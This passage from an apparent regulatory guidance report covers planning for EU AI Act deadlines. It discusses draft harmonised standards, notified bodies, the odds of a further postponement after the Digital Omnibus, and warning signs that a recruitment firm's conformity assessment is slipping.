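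Waiting would also bring less certainty than the firm might hope. According to DIN, the draft risk management standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Even with the standard, the firm will have to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many.

The published standard may also differ little from the draft on sale today. Under the measures of October 2025, CEN-CENELEC can skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry goes well, and leave the comments for the next version. A firm can therefore work from the draft with more confidence than usual. But work on the next version begins immediately after publication, so the firm should budget for a revision.

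A biometric provider cannot plan in this way. If the standards are late and it has no notified body, it cannot lawfully launch a new system on 2 December, even if its own tests are good. It should approach notified bodies in early 2027 and cancel the arrangement if the standards arrive in time.

### Waiting for another postponement

No EU institution or large business association appears to have called for another delay since the Digital Omnibus entered into force in July, though some companies will be tempted to wait for one. The reasons for the first delay remain, since most standards are still missing and notified bodies may be scarce in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Digital Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Her complaint is that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk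 systems, which is a reason to change the rules rather than delay them again.

The authorities also seem to be preparing to apply the rules. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, reports that the AI Board, where the member states coordinate, had enforcement priorities and conformity assessment before sale on the agenda for its 17 September meeting. An agenda is weak evidence of how strict the authorities will be.

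The Digital Omnibus took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force. At that pace, a new date would take effect before the current deadline only if the Commission proposed it by 27 March 2027 for Annex III systems, or by 26 November 2027 for Annex I systems. If the relevant date passes without a proposal, a company should plan as if its deadline is final.

Parliament and Council can move faster, as they did with sustainability reporting in 2025, so a proposal in September 2027 could still pass just in time. By then, however, the recruitment firm would have done most of its work, and a firm that had waited would have no time left if the proposal failed. A late postponement is also more likely to be narrow, and might cover only systems that need a notified body.

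### Signs that the plan is slipping

The recruitment firm should be worried if it has no signed agreement with its model supplier by the end of March, because it needs information from the supplier to explain the model's known weaknesses and complete the documentation. It should also be worried if the supplier announces that it will retire the model in 2028, because replacing the model could require a new assessment soon after launch.

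Problems in the spring are easiest to see in the tests. If engineers are running tests in June and nobody has written down what result would count as a failure, the risk work from February is unfinished, even if the project plan marks it complete. It is also unfinished if the sales team is promising a use that is not in the inventory, such as choosing staff for promotion.

By the end of September, the firm should know which version it will assess. If developers are still changing the model in October, the assessment will cover a different version from the one the firm sells. The firm would then have to freeze the design or delay the launch, and delaying is safer if tests have found a bias that it has not yet corrected.

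For a maker of lifts or medical devices, the most important sign is whether its notified body has applied for designation by 28 January 2028. If it has not, the maker has six months to find another, while its competitors may be looking too.
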